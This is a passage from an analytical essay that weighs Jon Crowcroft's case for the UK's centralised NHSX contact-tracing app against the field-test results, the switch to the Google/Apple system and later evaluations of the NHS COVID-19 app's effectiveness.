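Crowcroft concluded that either design requires people to trust the test centres, and that the people who run them in the NHS are "basically the same people" who would run a central server. He was right about the need for trust. Troncoso and colleagues also accepted that the health authority learns about contacts who come forward. Test centres also have people's names, which NHSX's server would not have.

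NHSX's design would still reveal more than the decentralised one. The test centre doesn't learn about contacts who don't come for a test, or how long or how closely anyone met A. NHSX's server would receive those details for every phone that A's had logged in four weeks, including phones whose owners were never warned. The test centre also has to guess at each new case's contacts, while a central server could search the whole country's uploads.

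### Self-reports and distrust

Crowcroft put more weight on the shortage of tests in the post of 9 July, after the UK had dropped the centralised app. He blamed the shortage on the government's failure to expand testing despite offers from research laboratories. Without enough tests, the app had to rely on people reporting their own symptoms. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and each false one could make contacts isolate for a week or more. The service therefore needed to trace the index case and perhaps block people who repeatedly made false reports.

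This is a good reason to make the reporter traceable, but traceability doesn't require a central record of contacts. A decentralised app could have required a code from the 111 phone line, as in the amber alert that Crowcroft described in April, and 111 would have known who had asked for the code. Centralised apps didn't have to use self-reports, either. France kept a centralised design, and Lynskey and Veale quote the French digital minister as insisting that only people with positive tests should be able to declare an infection.

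The July post also contradicted the one of 14 May. Crowcroft now said that testing contacts wouldn't "help set them free", because recently infected people typically don't test positive until they have symptoms, and some never develop any. If a negative test can't end isolation, contacts have less reason to get tested quickly, and the agency can infer less from who turns up. An early negative result also doesn't prove that a warning was a false alarm, which makes retuning harder.

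Crowcroft also wanted more data than he had defended collecting in May. He thought it would be useful to know whether people met indoors, outdoors or in a vehicle, and whether they were in pairs or groups. These details could have improved public advice, but his earlier reassurance had relied partly on the absence of location data. Lynskey and Veale had already warned that NHSX's design allowed users to volunteer their location later. Combined with proximity records, one person's location reveals where the people nearby were, even if they did not agree to share it.

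He also argued that the government, by failing to provide tests and doubting users' honesty, had shown that it didn't trust the public. In his view, decentralised apps implied that the public didn't trust the health service, even though people would have to trust it if they fell ill. He called this a "hidden toxic message".

British surveys suggest that many people did trust the NHS with a central record:

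- Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Attitudes to digital contact tracing*, ran a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between options with different combinations of features. Respondents preferred a centralised NHS system to a decentralised one. Warning them about data theft didn't significantly change their preferences. They also liked some human involvement alongside the app, as Crowcroft did.
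- McDonald, in *Should the NHS lead the UK's contact tracing app?* (2020), reported a nationally representative survey of 2,167 people, conducted with Carsten Maple, one of Crowcroft's co-authors on test certificates. People were generally willing to use a centralised app if the NHS ran it. Most put controlling the pandemic ahead of privacy, but a substantial minority thought any loss of privacy was too high a price.
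- Yesberg, Pósch and colleagues (2020), in *Track, trace and trust*, also found more support for a centralised NHS system. They thought mass support would depend on limiting the intrusion on privacy.

These results are evidence against the assumption that the public shared specialists' objections to centralisation, but they don't show that people saw decentralised apps as an insult to the NHS. The preference may have had more to do with the NHS than with where the matching happened. McDonald thought NHS control could reassure people under either design.

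Crowcroft feared that both kinds of app would increase distrust of health science and perhaps strengthen the anti-vaccination movement. He offered no evidence for this, and the survey findings don't support it because they concern attitudes to apps, not vaccines.

### Two ways to protect the data

Crowcroft's talk slides propose handling a central store either by keeping the data in "secure MPC" or by trusting the NHS "not to be bozos", with GDPR as the safeguard. Both the deck cited earlier and another version, *C-19 Tracker/Tracer Smart Phone Apps*, link to the post of 5 May, so they must be later than that post.

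Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several organisations calculate a result together without seeing one another's data. Suppose two phones recorded 7 and 12 encounters, and researchers need only the total. Every sum keeps only its last two digits, so 107 counts as 7. The first phone splits its 7 into 58 and 49, which add up to 107. The second splits its 12 into 31 and 81, which add up to 112. One server receives 58 and 31, and gets 89. The other receives 49 and 81, which add up to 130, and gets 30. Adding 89 and 30 gives 119, so the total is 19. If each phone chooses its split at random, neither server can tell how many encounters either phone recorded.

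Splitting the data into shares held on separate servers could let epidemiologists get agreed statistics without giving any one organisation the whole contact graph. It would protect against a hacker who broke into one server, but the servers' operators could still recover the data by pooling their shares. The operators would therefore have to be independent of each other, and the slides don't say who they would be. Complicated calculations on a graph also take far more work than adding two numbers.

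Crowcroft supported legal safeguards beyond existing law. On 22 May, he and Veale were among the respondents in *Response to the JCHR draft Digital Contact Tracing (Data Protection) Bill* (Chowdhury, Coldicutt and colleagues, 2020), which supported the committee's proposed safeguards and sought to strengthen them. The same day, according to University College London, the Health Secretary rejected the immediate need for new legislation.

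## What did the UK's switch show about Crowcroft's arguments?

On 18 June 2020, six weeks after the Isle of Wight trial began, the government stopped developing the centralised app and switched to one based on the Google/Apple system. The official announcement, *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*, gave only technical reasons. Field tests had found problems with "detecting contacts on specific operating systems", which the developers couldn't solve with the app as it stood.

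The announcement did not include detection rates, but officials had sent them to the Health Secretary three days earlier. *NHS COVID 19 App* (Gould and Bailie, 2020) reported repeated field tests of both versions and advised the government to switch. Gould ran NHSX, and Mark Bailie was a senior official at NHS Test and Trace, the new national tracing service.

### The field tests

| | NHSX app | Google/Apple version |
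|---|---|---|
| Android encounters detected | 69% | 99% |
| iPhone encounters detected | 4% | 99% |
| Distance | average error of 0.5 m, on simulated data | no estimate, only a score for signal loss |
| Duration | varied widely, often too short | more consistent, often too long |

BBC News' *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model* put the NHSX app's Android rate at about 75 per cent. The difference may come from a planned fix for problems with Huawei phones, which Gould and Bailie expected to add about five percentage points.

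They blamed the iPhone result on a flaw that made iPhones broadcast their own codes without receiving anyone else's. In a centralised design, this meant iPhone owners could receive warnings but would hardly ever trigger them. Suppose A has an iPhone, B has an Android phone, and they travel together by train. B's phone logs A's code, but A's phone logs nothing. If B falls ill, B uploads A's code and the server can warn A. If A falls ill, A uploads an almost empty log, so B gets no warning.

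The NHSX app estimated distance better than the Google/Apple version. An algorithm from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, had cut the NHSX app's average error from about 3.3 metres to 0.5, though only on simulated data. BBC News reported that the Google/Apple version sometimes couldn't distinguish a phone in a pocket one metre away from a phone in a hand three metres away.

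Both versions also mismeasured how long contacts lasted. The field tests lasted a little over ten minutes, and the NHSX app tended to record less than that, so it would have missed some real contacts. The Google/Apple version typically took a reading every three minutes and rounded the duration up to the next multiple of five, so a contact of 12 or 13 minutes became 15 and could trigger a false warning under a 15-minute rule.

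Gould and Bailie concluded that neither version was ready. They chose the Google/Apple version because they thought its distance problem would be easier to solve than the NHSX app's iPhone problem. They accepted a delay, since they expected the NHSX app to be ready by early July and the replacement by mid-August.

### Crowcroft and the iPhone problem

Crowcroft had spotted this risk early. In his 10 April post, he asked whether Apple would keep a centralised app out of its App Store or stop it from running in the background, and promised to update the post when he found out. On 5 May he wrote that NHSX's Bluetooth worked, didn't need the phone to be always on, and "isn't blocked by Apple/Google". But he added that the method was "a bit of a hack" and might limit the detection of "some contacts".

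Crowcroft was right that Apple hadn't banned the app, since people on the Isle of Wight could install it. But the "some contacts" the app missed were 96 per cent of those on iPhones. BBC News' *Contact-tracing app* describes the fault as a failure to detect contacts between iPhones when they were asleep. DP-3T's supporters had been saying something close to this when Crowcroft accused them of "incorrect assumptions".

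NHSX was also confident enough to start a public trial that week, but on 6 May, the day after Crowcroft's post, it began building a second version as a fallback that met Google and Apple's requirements. Singapore and Australia, which also had centralised apps, both admitted to difficulties with iPhones. Gould and Bailie noted that Australia had improved its detection to between 25 and 50 per cent. A better workaround might therefore have improved the NHSX app's performance somewhat, but there was no sign of one that would reach 99 per cent.

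In his post of 9 July, three weeks after the switch, Crowcroft defended the reasons for centralising without mentioning the iPhone results. The shortage of tests, which he discussed at length, helps explain why NHSX designed the app as it did, but not why the government abandoned it.

### Engineering or privacy?

The officials, Gould and Bailie, based their recommendation on the test results, though they listed privacy among the reasons other countries had changed course and mentioned it in their suggested wording for the public. They had also reviewed what the health service would lose, including information that only a contact graph could provide. Their advice doesn't support the law firm Burges Salmon's (2020) interpretation of the switch as a decision that the benefits of centralising no longer outweighed the privacy and security risks.

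Hancock (2020), in *Health and Social Care Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, blamed Apple, saying "our app won't work, because Apple won't change their system". He said that the NHSX app could measure distance, unlike the companies' version. This overstated the evidence, because the half-metre error came from simulated data.

Privacy still influenced the outcome, because it determined which apps could work properly on an iPhone. Apple and Google let health authorities use their system only if the app was decentralised and didn't use geolocation. NHSX therefore couldn't give its centralised app the same access to Bluetooth as the decentralised app it was tested against. The tests showed that Britain couldn't run a good centralised app on iPhones without Apple's cooperation, but not whether a central record would have been as useful as Crowcroft thought.

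In April Crowcroft had praised Apple and Google's interface as the more ethical option. In June the interface's conditions helped to end the design he had defended in May. Google told BBC News that the two companies had consulted public health experts, including some in the UK, and had built a set of functions for others to use rather than a finished app. Health authorities could therefore design most of the app but could not choose where the matching happened.

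The conditions affected later plans too. *The NHS COVID-19 app* (2020), the data protection assessment for the second app's August trial, mentions an option to let users send contact tracers the data on their phones, including the venues they had visited. Officials still had to review whether this would be lawful and proportionate. A list of venues shows where someone has been, even if they agree to share it, so the plan was hard to reconcile with the companies' ban on geolocation.

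The switch also had a practical advantage that neither side of the privacy argument had emphasised. BBC News reported that a Google/Apple app would be easier to connect with Ireland's and Germany's apps, while the European Commission expected France's centralised app to have difficulties. Veale welcomed the decision but called the delay unnecessary.

### The post of 22 July

By July Crowcroft was defending decentralised apps against their critics. In *confusion regarding privacy of decentralised ("gapple") based BLE contact tracing apps*, he complained that some publications were blaming the Swiss, German and Irish apps for what the operating systems did. Apple and Google can collect data through location services and networks, but that doesn't mean a health service's app collects it.

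He told readers to look at the Irish app's code, which the Irish health service had published. He also pointed to Irish researchers' measurements of the data that European apps sent from people's phones. These measurements were separate from the Trinity College Dublin research that Gould and Bailie cited in June, which was about the accuracy of Bluetooth.

The distinction between app and operating system helps people decide whether to trust the health service. If the app doesn't upload a list of contacts, the health service can't misuse one, whatever Google or Apple may collect. The distinction helps less in deciding whether to install the app, because nobody can run the app without the operating system. It also doesn't answer Hoepman's objection, which was about a tracing function inside the operating system.

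Crowcroft then turned to whether decentralised apps work, and suggested that a health service could still retune one, but more slowly. He didn't acknowledge the change from May's "nigh on impossible", but the new position is much weaker because it concerns how long retuning takes rather than whether it can be done.

He also wrote that "we dont actually care about the distance between phones". He argued for judging the app by how many infected people it finds and gets to isolate, without also isolating "zillions" of others. An app could misjudge distance by a metre and still warn mostly the right people. But Hancock had called measuring distance "mission critical". The second app offered a chance to find out how much measuring distance mattered.

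### Retuning the second app

The app launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020 (Department of Health and Social Care, *NHS COVID-19 app launches across England and Wales*, 2020). It had more than 19 million downloads by 25 October, according to *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*.

Measuring distance remained a weakness. BBC News reported in *Contact-tracing app* that the new app could wrongly register a close contact in a third of cases. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at Surrey University, thought the abandoned app had "a significant advantage" in measuring distances up to about eight metres. The abandoned app also ran on more phones, because the new one did not work on iPhones made before 2015 or Android phones with older software.

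The developers did retune it. The *NHS COVID-19 app privacy notice* describes a newer mode of the Google/Apple system and a new risk algorithm, which together made contact tracing more accurate. These changes alone don't show that the developers could learn from infections, as Crowcroft wanted, because engineers can improve distance estimates by testing phones in a laboratory.

Better evidence comes from a study of 7 million contacts by Ferretti and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023. The researchers compared the app's risk scores with how often contacts led to reported infections. If infections become more common as the score rises, the score reflects real risk, and health officials can use it to set the threshold for a warning. Kendall, who worked on several of the evaluations, summarised the study in her March 2026 review and reports that the app measured risk well.

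Duration was particularly important. The median contact lasted 0.7 hours, while the median contact that led to an infection lasted six hours. Household contacts made up about 6 per cent of the total but 40 per cent of transmissions, so a household contact was roughly ten times as likely to cause an infection as any other. A simple 15-minute rule treats twenty minutes in a café and a whole day at home alike.

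These results support Crowcroft's July argument. In the June tests, the Google/Apple version was poor at estimating distance but more consistent at estimating duration, and it later identified risky contacts well. The results also contradict what he wrote in May about retuning. His warning about speed holds up better, at least for the published analysis, which came out three years after the app.

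Kendall also reports that people who received a warning were always at least twice as likely to be infected as a random member of the population. At the peak, in summer 2021, they were 77 times as likely to be infected as users who hadn't received one. People may be more likely to take a test after a warning, which could exaggerate such differences if researchers count only reported tests. Even so, the health service could compare users who had and hadn't received warnings without holding a list of who had met whom.

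### How many infections did it prevent?

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app had reduced cases by about 14 or 25 per cent in its first three months, depending on the method. According to Kendall, they found that each user who tested positive and agreed to contact tracing protected about one other person from infection. They also compared areas with different uptake and found that each additional percentage point of uptake reduced cases by 1 to 2 per cent.

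Comparisons between areas are hard to interpret because places where many people install a tracing app may also have more people who can work from home or who are more careful in general. A researcher who doesn't allow for these differences will overestimate how many infections the app prevented. The gap between 14 and 25 per cent shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

The results support Crowcroft's view that an app can help without 60 per cent uptake. More than 18 million people used the app, around 30 per cent of the population of England and Wales. The results are weaker evidence on whether an app is worthwhile at 5 or 10 per cent.

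In a later study, Kendall and colleagues' central estimates were that the app prevented 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 10,000 deaths in its first year. About 4,000 of the prevented deaths were in January and February 2021, before most people had been vaccinated.

The evaluators came from the Oxford group that had proposed the app. In written evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a scientist described helping to design the app and then analysing it, while their team worked as consultants to NHSX and other health bodies. An independent estimate would be more convincing, though this involvement is no reason to dismiss the findings.

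Kendall attributes much of the uncertainty to the app's privacy protections and the limited data it collected. Gould and Bailie had warned in June 2020 that decentralised apps would be difficult to evaluate because they didn't share users' data. Crowcroft's case for central records is stronger on evaluation than on retuning, because a health service that held the records might have known more precisely how many infections the app prevented.

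Nobody can say whether a centralised app would have prevented more. Kendall's group found that the Isle of Wight's epidemic improved rapidly after the app's trial began there. But the island got the app as part of a wider test-and-trace programme, and the researchers had too little data to show that either had caused the improvement.

### Measuring the epidemic without a contact graph

In May, Crowcroft had also listed hotspots and epidemiology among the things decentralised apps could hardly do. The second app did more of both than he expected. Kendall says the app's data gave an estimate of R, the number of people each case infects, at least five days earlier than other methods. Researchers could tell whether a wave came from people meeting more often or from a more infectious variant. They could also see differences between regions and between household, recurring and fleeting contacts.

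They could even see the effect of particular events. During the Euro 2020 football tournament, in summer 2021, infections rose sharply around match days, and the excess made up 29 per cent of all transmissions the app recorded that month. On Christmas Day, users had many more household contacts than usual and fewer fleeting ones.

This was close to what Crowcroft had wanted from an app since March 2020, when he called for continuous and increasingly accurate measurement. But a national surge on match days is easier to detect than twelve infections at one party. Without a contact graph, researchers still couldn't link those twelve cases or trace chains of infection from them. Users could check in at venues by scanning a QR code, but in the design assessed in August 2020, the app didn't share those check-ins with contact tracers.

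### Tests and isolation

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that Britain had developed a reliable test by January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, and had stopped widespread community testing by March. This fits Crowcroft's complaint about the shortage of tests and his explanation of why the first app relied on self-reports.

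The inquiry's findings on isolation are less favourable to his April suggestion that people in caring jobs would want to act on warnings. It found that people asked to isolate had too little financial and practical support, which made it harder to comply, and it called for a UK-wide system with reliable financial support for isolation. It also found that the apps were hard to use for people with limited access to digital technology.
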